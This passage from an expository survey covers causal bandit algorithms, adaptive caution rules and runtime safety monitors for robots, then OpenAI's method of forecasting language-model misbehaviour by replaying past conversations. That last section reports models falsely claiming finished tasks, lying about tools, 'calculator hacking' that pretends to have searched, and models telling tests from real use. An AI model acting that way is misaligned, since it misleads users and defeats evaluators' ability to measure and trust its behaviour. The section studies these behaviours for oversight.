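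C-UCB at least settles on one drug. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that some popular bandit algorithms may never settle when their model of the outcome is wrong, and that this failure to settle can invalidate later statistical analysis of the data they collect.

### A test before every round

Bilodeau and colleagues' own algorithm uses the shortcut but keeps checking it against the direct averages. Its full name is the hypothesis-tested adaptive causal upper confidence bound algorithm, or HAC-UCB. It works as follows:

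1. It tries each action $4\sqrt{T}/|A|$ times and compares the observed distribution of $Z$ with the one supplied in advance. If they differ too much, it uses the observed distribution from then on.
2. It tries each action another $\sqrt{T}/|A|$ times.
3. Before every later round, it calculates two optimistic estimates for each action, one from that action's own results and one from the pooled data. If the two are close enough for every action, it picks the action that C-UCB would pick.
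4. The first time they are too far apart for any action, it switches to UCB and never switches back.

UCB is a fallback rule here because it does not use $Z$. The switch makes the algorithm compare the drugs by their own results, but does not make it choose a safer drug immediately.

The pooled estimate for drug 2 is too low, so the relevant limit is on how far the direct estimate may exceed the pooled one. This tolerance is

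$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n(a)}} + \frac{\sqrt{|A||Z|\log T}}{T^{1/4}}.$$

The first term allows for chance in the action's own results, and the second for errors in the distribution of $Z$. For a horizon of 10,000 patients, each drug gets 200 + 50 = 250 initial trials, and the tolerance is 0.384 + 0.607 = 0.99. Recovery rates cannot differ by more than 1, so hardly any failure of the shortcut could set off this alarm.

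In the example, the gap between the two optimistic estimates for drug 2 reaches only about 0.36 by the 10,000th patient. HAC-UCB therefore keeps choosing drug 1 and loses about 585 recoveries, compared with 600 for C-UCB and roughly 65 for UCB.

With a horizon of 100 million, each drug gets 25,000 initial trials and the tolerance falls to 0.086 + 0.054 = 0.14. The gap is about 0.05 after those trials and passes 0.14 after another 118,000 patients receive drug 1. HAC-UCB then switches to UCB, having lost about 8,600 recoveries. C-UCB goes on to lose six million, while UCB alone would have lost only about 300. In this example, an alarm is likely only if the horizon is at least around 1.5 million. No hospital has that many similar patients, though a large website can reach such numbers.

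### Why the alarm is so insensitive

The tolerance is wide partly because the algorithm allows few false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues apply a separate bound to every action, every value of $Z$ and every round, and add up the chances of error. For two drugs and 10,000 patients, they prove that the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 0.12%.

The test also checks a consequence of the assumption instead of the assumption itself. If the shortcut is valid, patients whose fever has gone should recover equally often on either drug. After the 500 initial trials, about 225 such patients have taken drug 1 and about 25 have taken drug 2. Around 70% of the first group and all of the second have recovered. If the true rate were 73% for both drugs, the chance of all 25 patients on drug 2 recovering would be about 0.04%. Comparing the drugs among these patients would therefore have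 exposed the false assumption before the algorithm started to use it.

Such comparisons are harder with 1,000 actions, because each combination of action and $Z$ has few results and there are many more chances of a false alarm. They can also lead the hospital to reject the shortcut when it is false but harmless. If drug 1 were much better, for instance, a small direct effect of drug 2 would not change which drug to choose. Even so, when choosing between a few actions, the hospital could detect the problem much sooner than HAC-UCB does.

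### What HAC-UCB guarantees

If the environment is conditionally benign and the supplied distribution of $Z$ is accurate enough, HAC-UCB's regret is of order $\sqrt{|Z|T}$, like C-UCB's. Otherwise, its regret is at most of order $T^{3/4}\sqrt{|A||Z|}$. Both rates omit logarithmic factors.

The exponent of 3/4 comes from the initial trials. The algorithm gives each action a number of trials proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so its direct estimates have errors of order $T^{-1/4}$. It cannot reliably detect a disagreement smaller than that. An undetected error that causes a loss of $T^{-1/4}$ per round can cause a total loss of $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The average loss per round still tends to zero, which is the main advantage over C-UCB.

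However, the constants in the theorem are large. With two actions and two values of $Z$, the bound exceeds the horizon $T$ until $T$ reaches about 100 billion rounds. An algorithm can never lose more than 1 per round, so the bound is not useful for shorter horizons. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound, as in the example with 100 million patients.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe environments in which C-UCB has linear regret but HAC-UCB detects the failure after roughly $\sqrt{T}\log T$ rounds. In these environments, HAC-UCB's total regret is of the same order as UCB's, up to logarithmic factors. The $T^{3/4}$ bound covers less obvious failures, which the test may never detect.

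### Why no algorithm can have the best of both

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match both C-UCB when the shortcut is valid and UCB when it is not. Any algorithm whose regret is always within a constant factor of $\sqrt{|A|T}$ must also have regret of that order in some environment where the shortcut is valid.

To see why, suppose the shortcut is valid and action 1 is better than every other action by a small amount $\Delta$. Then suppose one of the other actions is changed so that it earns more for one value of $Z$ and becomes the best by $\Delta$. That action's effect on $Z$ stays the same, so the algorithm can discover the change only by trying the action about $1/\Delta^2$ times.

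An algorithm that skips these trials loses about $\Delta$ in most rounds of the changed environment. If $\Delta$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{|A|/T}$, this loss violates the algorithm's guarantee. To keep the guarantee, an algorithm must run the trials for every action, even when the shortcut is valid and the trials are unnecessary. Each trial then loses $\Delta$, so the total loss is about $|A|/\Delta$, which is of order $\sqrt{|A|T}$ for this $\Delta$. C-UCB avoids this loss only because it assumes that no action has such a hidden advantage.

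### Simulations

Bilodeau and colleagues simulated one environment where the shortcut was valid and one where it was not, with 300 runs for each horizon. When the shortcut was valid, C-UCB and HAC-UCB had almost the same regret, which did not increase with the number of actions, whereas UCB's did. The conditions were ideal for pooling. One action nearly always produced one value of $Z$ and the rest nearly always produced the other, so C-UCB in effect had to compare only two groups of actions. The simulations also supplied the exact distribution of $Z$.

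In the second environment, C-UCB's regret was linear, as the theory predicts. HAC-UCB switched and kept its regret sublinear, but did worse than UCB. The researchers also tried Corral, a general method for combining bandit algorithms. It avoided linear regret in this environment but seemed to do worse than HAC-UCB at long horizons. When the shortcut was valid, Corral did worse than UCB.

De Kroon and colleagues had also tried to do without prior causal knowledge, by using causal-discovery algorithms to find a suitable $Z$ from the data. Their method did much better than ordinary bandit algorithms in simulations. However, Bilodeau and colleagues point out that its estimates can be biased, so it is not guaranteed to settle on the best action.

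### The price of not knowing

Bilodeau and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could improve on HAC-UCB's worst case without giving up its advantage when the shortcut is valid. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, showed that one can, and worked out the best possible trade-off. Let $R_1$ be an algorithm's guaranteed regret when the shortcut is valid and $R_2$ its guaranteed regret in general. Apart from logarithmic factors, and unless $R_2$ is linear, the two must satisfy

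$$R_1 R_2 \ge |A|\,T.$$

Every pair that satisfies this is achievable, as long as neither figure is below the best rate for its own case. The table applies this to 100 actions, four values of $Z$ and a million rounds. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the figures are useful only for comparing the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Regret if the shortcut is valid | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
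| UCB | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C-UCB | 2,000 | Proportional to the number of rounds |
| HAC-UCB | 2,000 | 630,000 |
| Dynamic balancing, set to match C-UCB | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Dynamic balancing, intermediate setting | 5,000 | 20,000 |

An algorithm that matches C-UCB's regret when the shortcut is valid has one-fifth of UCB's regret in that case, but five times UCB's regret in the worst case. In general, both factors are $\sqrt{|A|/|Z|}$. Liu and colleagues call the increase in the worst case the "price of adaptivity".

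The best setting depends on how sure the operator is that the shortcut is valid. If we treat the figures in the table as expected losses, an operator who thinks the shortcut is 80% likely to be valid should choose the intermediate setting. Its expected regret is 0.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 20,000 = 8,000, compared with 10,000 for UCB and 11,600 for the setting that matches C-UCB. Matching C-UCB is best only for an operator who is at least 96% sure, and UCB is best for anyone who is less than 50% sure. These thresholds are rough, because a typical failure of the shortcut may cause far less regret than the worst one.

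Dynamic balancing achieves the trade-off by choosing between C-UCB and UCB in each round. Each algorithm has a limit on how much regret it should have after a given number of rounds, and the method uses the active algorithm whose limit is currently lower. It deactivates an algorithm whose rewards fall too far behind the other's to be consistent with its limit, but can reactivate it if later results remove the inconsistency.

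Dynamic balancing therefore tests whether C-UCB is collecting enough reward, so a false but harmless assumption need not trigger a change. HAC-UCB instead tests whether two estimates agree. Liu and colleagues suggest that HAC-UCB does worse because it runs C-UCB without interruption until the alarm, so large losses can build up.

### Knowing how actions affect Z

The shortcut also depends on knowing how likely each value of $Z$ is under each action. Liu and colleagues prove that an algorithm without this knowledge cannot beat UCB's worst-case rate, even if the environment is conditionally benign. Errors of order $\sqrt{1/T}$ in these probabilities preserve the benefit, but errors of order $\sqrt{|A|/T}$ can remove it. With a million rounds and 100 actions, these error sizes are about 0.001 and 0.01.

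Estimating a probability to within 0.001 takes on the order of a million trials, so knowledge that precise has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier experiments. If it comes from ordinary records, confounding could bias it.

HAC-UCB's first check catches only large errors of this kind. In the two-drug example with a horizon of 10,000, the algorithm replaces the supplied probability that a drug removes the fever only if it differs from the observed rate by more than 61 percentage points. With a horizon of 100 million, the threshold is about 9 points.

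### When the environment changes

All these guarantees assume that each action's effects stay the same throughout. Under that assumption, a permanent switch makes sense, because a shortcut that is false now will stay false. The only unnecessary switches are false alarms, which are rare.

A permanent switch can become a mistake if the environment changes. Suppose the shortcut fails during an epidemic because a new virus changes how fever relates to recovery, and becomes valid again a year later. HAC-UCB has no rule for switching back, so it would keep using UCB after the epidemic and never regain the benefit of pooling. Some robots, by contrast, can become less cautious after good outcomes.

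UCB is also slow to respond to change because it averages all of an action's past results with equal weight. A long good record can hide a recent decline, as it can in a classifier's average error since deployment.

A change before the switch may never set off the alarm. Suppose the shortcut is valid at first and drug 1 is better, so HAC-UCB gives nearly everyone drug 1 after the initial trials. The manufacturer then improves drug 2 in a way that does not affect fever. The direct estimate for drug 2 still comes from patients who took the old version, so it still agrees with the pooled estimate. Like the lender that never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid, the hospital would learn of the improvement only if it kept giving drug 2 to some patients.

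## Robots that adjust their caution after each outcome

HAC-UCB tightens its rule once and never relaxes it. That would suit a delivery robot badly, since the square it crosses may be crowded at noon and empty an hour later. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule that makes a robot slightly more or less cautious after every outcome. The rule does not test whether a discrepancy is too large to be chance, so it needs no alarm.

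### The update rule

A single number, $\lambda$, sets how bold the robot's decisions are. After each step, the robot observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and changes the number to

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average loss that the operator will accept, and $\eta$ determines how strongly each outcome moves $\lambda$.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, $\eta$ = 0.1, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure lowers $\lambda$ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A step without a failure raises it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so nineteen such steps offset one failure. $\lambda$ therefore has no net change if the robot fails once in every 20 steps, which is the 5% target. If the robot fails more often, $\lambda$ falls and the robot becomes more cautious.

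This rule reacts to bad luck as strongly as to a real change. Overreacting does little harm, because it only makes the robot a little too cautious for the next nineteen steps.

### Why the average loss stays near the target

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\lambda_{T+1} = \lambda_1 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\varepsilon - \ell_t),$$

and rearranging this gives the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

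This is simple arithmetic and holds for any sequence of outcomes. The average loss can stay well above the target only if $\lambda$ keeps falling without limit.

To rule that out, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that some setting, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, is cautious enough. Whenever $\lambda$ stays at or below it for $K$ steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must be at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happens around the robot. The $K$ steps give the robot time to slow down or turn. Since $\lambda$ falls by less than $\eta$ per step, it can never drop more than $K\eta$ below the safe setting. If it starts no more than $\eta$ below that setting, then after $K$ or more steps

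$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t \le \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{T}.$$

With $\lambda_1$ = 0.5, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ = 0 and $K$ = 1, the limit in the example is 11% after 100 steps and 5.6% after 1,000.

The outcomes don't have to be independent or come from a stable distribution. The limit holds even if people react to the robot, so performativity, which misled the hospital monitors, doesn't invalidate it. The method still relies on the causal assumption that enough caution makes the losses small. The data cannot guarantee this, and the researchers say that justifying it takes knowledge of the particular system.

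A long run of successes can make the robot slow to react. After 1,000 steps without a failure, $\lambda$ has risen by 5, and bringing it back down takes 53 failures in a row. The operator can prevent this by capping $\lambda$. The limit on the average loss still holds if the cap is at or above the safe setting, because a cap can only make $\lambda$ lower than the updates alone would.

### A conveyor belt and a crowded square

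In one simulation, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and $\lambda$ is the speed of the belt. A faster belt brings more items, but the robot fails to grasp a larger share of them, up to 20% at full speed. The target failure rate was 5%, which corresponds to a quarter of full speed, but the controller did not know this. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the controller's average failure rate stayed within the target, and it did as well as a controller that had the right speed from the start. The bandit algorithm UCB, set to maximise successful grasps, picked more items but exceeded the 5% target. The simulation's formulas give about 4.75 successful grasps per step at a quarter of full speed and 8 at full speed, so meeting the target reduces output by about 40%.

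The main experiment placed a virtual robot in a drone video of pedestrians at Stanford University. The robot had to cross a busy area using a model's forecasts of where people would walk. The loss was the negative of the robot's distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres. In this experiment only, a higher $\lambda$ meant more caution. The researchers compared the controller with planners of fixed caution and with adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the area around each forecast position after the forecast misses.

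| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Average distance | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, $\eta$ = 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, $\eta$ = 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Conformal controller, $\eta$ = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Adaptive conformal inference, fastest setting | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
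| Always very cautious | Never | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

The conformal controller was faster than adaptive conformal inference because it reacted only to people who came close to the robot. Adaptive conformal inference enlarged its areas even when the model misjudged a pedestrian on the far side of the square, and this often blocked the robot's path.

The guarantee does not explain why the robot avoided collisions, since every planner in the table met the target of 2 metres on average, including the one that ignored pedestrians and collided. The controller helped by quickly giving more weight to avoiding people when somebody was near, which it could do only if it learned fast enough. The evidence is thin because it comes from one video with one starting point and one goal.

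*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) used the same update rule to tighten or loosen a robot's safety constraints on videos from the same collection. The loss measured how much looser the robot's constraint was than the correct one. Across five targets from −0.4 to 0.4, the average loss always ended within 0.014 of the target, but this was a poor guide to whether the robot hit anyone. The number of video frames with a collision was 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18, compared with 14 for a robot that never adjusted its constraints.

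A robot with perfect forecasts that did not adjust its caution still spent 13 frames in collision, because its motion did not exactly match the speeds the planner had chosen.

### When the first failure is fatal

The limit on average loss says nothing about any single moment. In the numerical example, the limit after the first step is above 100%, so it allows the robot to fail immediately. If each step carries a 5% chance of a fatal accident, the average loss is on target, but the chance of surviving 100 steps is

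$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

An average also treats frequent small harms as equivalent to rare large ones. If a scrape has a loss of 0.1 and a crash a loss of 1, ten scrapes count the same as one crash. Standard adaptive conformal inference does not distinguish scrapes from crashes at all. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that it controls how often violations occur but not how serious they are.

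Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that most learning algorithms with guarantees on regret assume that every mistake is recoverable. Their goal is instead to maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They prove that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't keep asking a mentor for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, their algorithm's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero over time.

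A robot without a mentor could refuse to act on unfamiliar inputs, as *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proposes, but this helps only if doing nothing is safe. A robot could also begin cautiously and relax later. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) is most pessimistic at the start, when it has little data, and then adjusts its margin to the forecast errors it observes. Its guarantee covers only the share of steps on which the error exceeds the margin, so an early accident is still possible.

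### Testing a safety certificate

Engineers can also choose a condition for a monitor to test, let a learned controller run freely until the monitor raises an alarm, and then hand control to a simpler controller that they have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, as a way to use controllers that are too complex to verify.

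One candidate is a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that gives every state of the robot a number. It has to meet three conditions:

- $B$ is never negative.
- $B$ is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
- Wherever the robot is in the safe region, the expected value of $B$ at the next step is no higher than its present value.

If all three hold, the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe region is at most the starting value of $B$. This follows from Ville's inequality, with $B$ in place of the bettor's wealth.

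When a neural network learns $B$ from data, the third condition may be false, either because the training data were too sparse or because the robot now moves differently. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test it against the robot's observed motion. After each step, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + b_t\,\big(B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)\big),$$

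where the bet $b_t$ depends only on the past. If the certificate is valid, $B$ does not rise on average, and the wealth obeys the same limit on false alarms as a test martingale.

The simplest bet is $1/B(x_t)$, which makes the wealth equal to the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 10. If $B$ starts at 0.05, the alarm sounds when $B$ reaches 0.5. If $B$ starts at 0.2, the alarm doesn't sound until $B$ reaches 2, although the robot may already have left the safe region when $B$ reaches 1.

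Cao and colleagues therefore use an adaptive bet. The bettor stakes nothing while $B$ has recently been falling and stakes more when it has been rising steadily. Recent changes count more than old ones, because otherwise an early fall in $B$ could hide a later rise. They tested both bets on two simulated systems with false certificates and counted the starting positions from which the alarm rate exceeded the limit for a valid certificate. With the adaptive bet, the rate exceeded the limit from 80% of starting positions in one system and 78% in the other, compared with 18% and 24% for the simple bet.

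### A robot arm that locks its brakes

The researchers then tried the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack, without leaving a box-shaped workspace. The researchers introduced six faults, such as a rotation of every horizontal command or a constant force on the hand, and tested each one 30 times. When the monitor raised an alarm, a protective stop cut the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

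| Fault | Left the workspace, no stop | Left the workspace, with stop | Completed the task, no stop | Completed the task, with stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated by 137° | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated by 180° | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Force of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
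| All 180 runs | 83 | 19 | 12 | 10 |

The stop reduced the number of runs in which the arm left the workspace from 83 to 19, out of 180 faulty runs. It also prevented two tasks from being completed, both under the weaker force, where the arm never left the workspace even without the stop. The monitor raised an alarm in 137 runs, so at least 54 alarms stopped an arm that would have stayed inside. These stops did little harm, because few of those runs would have completed the task.

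In one run with the bottle, the alarm came at step 154. Without the stop, the arm left at step 206, which is 2.6 seconds later at 20 steps a second. Under some faults, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, about two seconds after it started, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

Much of this success depended on lowering the alarm threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. The arm left the workspace despite the stop in 40 runs with the ordinary threshold, and in 65 with a threshold that started higher. There were no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault at any of these settings, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 10%.

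A real robot would probably do worse. The certificate used 134 exact quantities from the simulator, including the objects' positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

### Should the monitor look for shift or for danger?

Even a correct alarm from this monitor doesn't always mean the robot is in danger. In another of the simulations, a disturbance made the certificate false, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs. The system didn't leave its safe region in any of them, so stopping it would have prevented no accidents.

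Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, make a similar objection to monitors that stop the learned component from acting when they detect distribution shift. Many shifts are harmless, so these monitors can cause needless interruptions and alarm fatigue. When no human can take over, the system is left doing nothing. Lin and Lee would rather monitor safety directly and correct the problem so that the system can continue.

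They give an example of each part from their own work. The first is a monitor for simulated vehicles that forecasts the vehicle's path and how close the vehicle will come to breaking a safety rule. It adds a margin for forecast error and raises an alarm if the vehicle might break the rule. The second removes noise from corrupted camera images or adjusts their contrast until they resemble the training images. This restored part of the accuracy an image classifier had lost. Similarly, Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, looks for signs of impending failure, such as inconsistent movements or a lack of progress.

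However, monitoring safety directly usually requires forecasting what the robot and its surroundings will do next, and a shift can make that forecast wrong too. Lin and Lee acknowledge that the safety monitor must keep working under the shift.

Cao and colleagues used three more runs to estimate how the faulty robot arm responded to commands, then corrected the commands accordingly. The arm left the workspace in only one of the 180 runs and completed 101 tasks instead of 12. The correction worked because it addressed the false causal assumption that a command would move the arm as it had during training. It suited these faults, which all changed how the arm responded to horizontal commands, but it would not have helped if the camera had been at fault.

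Stopping early can leave too little data for such a repair. In the bowl task with commands rotated by 137° or 180°, the lowered threshold stopped the arm after 23 to 38 steps, and only one of the 20 repaired runs succeeded. With the ordinary threshold, the alarms came later and 16 succeeded.

### Recovery needs an action that still works

One objection to Lin and Lee is that a system can recover only if it still has a safe action available when the alarm sounds. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which is about learned controllers in mobile networks, distinguishes the safe region from the recoverable region, where the fallback can still bring the system back. It calls confusing the two a common error.

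Suppose a robot may stray up to 1 metre from its path. Without correction, the deviation grows by 10% per step, and the fallback can reduce it by at most 8 centimetres per step. At 90 centimetres, the deviation grows by 9 centimetres and the fallback removes only 8, so the robot will leave the safe region even though it is still inside when the fallback takes over. The fallback works only below 80 centimetres, so the alarm has to come before the deviation reaches that point.

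Some methods do not need a perfectly safe fallback. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new decision rule may depart from an existing one, which can be any rule whose risk the operator is willing to accept. That standard is reasonable for grasping objects on a conveyor belt, where a few failures do little damage. However, someone must already have measured the existing rule's risk under conditions like the current ones, and the method may need recalibration after those conditions change.

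Standing still is not always safe either. In the Stanford experiment, adaptive conformal inference sometimes enlarged its areas so much that no path remained. The robot then had to stop, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it. These pedestrians were recordings that could not react to the virtual robot, so real people would probably have walked around it more often. But if people keep running into a stationary robot, stopping cannot serve as $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. Unless some other setting is safe, the guarantee on average loss fails as well.

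## Forecasts of language-model misbehaviour before release

OpenAI uses records of what people asked its previous language model to forecast how often a new one will misbehave. A developer can therefore learn something about a model before releasing it, whereas a robot has to act before it can learn from the outcome. After release, OpenAI can compare the forecasts with what happened, and if the new model misbehaves more often than expected, it can fall back on the previous one.

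### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which they call deployment simulation:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
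4. Another language model grades each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader assesses real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts do not cover them.

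Using real conversations in tests also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

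### In what sense the forecasts were blind

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before the release. Any margin was a matter of hours, because their measurements began on 12 March, which by their own definition was seven days after release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April. The outcomes already existed by then, because the measurement period had ended more than three weeks earlier, but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April.

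After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with, and both corrections made their method look worse. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

| Forecasts | Compared with assuming no change | Compared with difficult prompts |
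|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either of two alternatives. The first assumes that each rate of misbehaviour will stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The second converts results from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, into rates. The final comparison with the second alternative falls just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the researchers do not count it as confirmation because they made corrections after seeing the outcomes.

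### Right about direction, less so about rates

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, the researchers could compare it with the difficult prompts in 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%).

Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were on extremism, where no model ever failed the test and the result was always a tie. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation's only error was on sexual content from GPT-5.2, where it predicted that the rate would fall by about a third, but the rate rose by two thirds.

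The reported correlation between forecast and realised rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcomes. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, and simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts gives 0.87.

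To test whether the simulation beat the no-change forecast, the researchers scored each forecast rate $p$ by how surprising it made the outcome. If the grader flagged $K$ of $N$ replies, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a worse average, so the study does not support the hypothesis that it beats the no-change forecast overall. Three categories account for most of this:

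| Category | GPT-5.2 rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better forecast in eight of those 11 categories, compared with three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about these larger changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer cannot use the simulation only where it works best.

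### The failure on calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers say their audit would have found it before that release, though they ran the audit only afterwards. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

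There are two possible reasons for such an error. The test environment may not have been realistic, or people may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2. To separate them, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Write $r(5.4)$ for the realised rate, $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's users, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers its own users again in the simulation. Then

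$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares real and simulated replies to the same kind of requests, so it measures how unrealistic the environment is. The second compares two sets of requests in the same environment.

The researchers found that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about eight. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed that difference.

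A developer can make this split only after release, because it requires the new model's own conversations. Before release, the developer can replay the old model on its own conversations and measure the simulation's error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, describes this test on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

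The report also forecasts changes by comparing simulations of the two models, instead of comparing a simulation with real use. A distortion that affects both models equally cancels out, as a constant bias did in the hospital monitors. But an unrealistic tool may affect one model more than the other. The GPT-5.6 simulation contained no calculator hacking, but this is reassuring only if the same setup reproduces the behaviour in a model known to have it.

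Changes in users' requests caused smaller errors in this study, perhaps because the four models were similar. A model with a new tool could attract new kinds of requests that a replay of old conversations would not contain. Requests also change while a model is in use. In the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during a single release than from one release to the next.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

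Tools are an even bigger problem for coding agents, which may run hundreds of commands that change files or contact other systems. OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the response to each command, because running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The second model gets the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services.

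The researchers tested whether simulated continuations look real, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, its coding agent. Another model compared one real and one simulated continuation and mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. In the GPT-5.6 report, the figure was 42%. A continuation can look real and still contain too little misbehaviour, so comparing the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour matters more than this test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates on coding work agreed roughly within their margins of error.

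### How a forecast could trigger a rollback

A developer could use such forecasts to decide when to withdraw a new model. The rule that follows is an illustration and does not come from OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI had graded one reply from each of the first 10,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, it would have expected 0.17 cases of calculator hacking. If cases are independent, the probability of three or more is

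$$1 - e^{-0.17}\left(1 + 0.17 + \frac{0.17^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.0007.$$

Three cases would therefore be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. At the actual rate of 35.2, the chance of at least three cases is 68%, so OpenAI would probably have found the error within the first 10,000 conversations.

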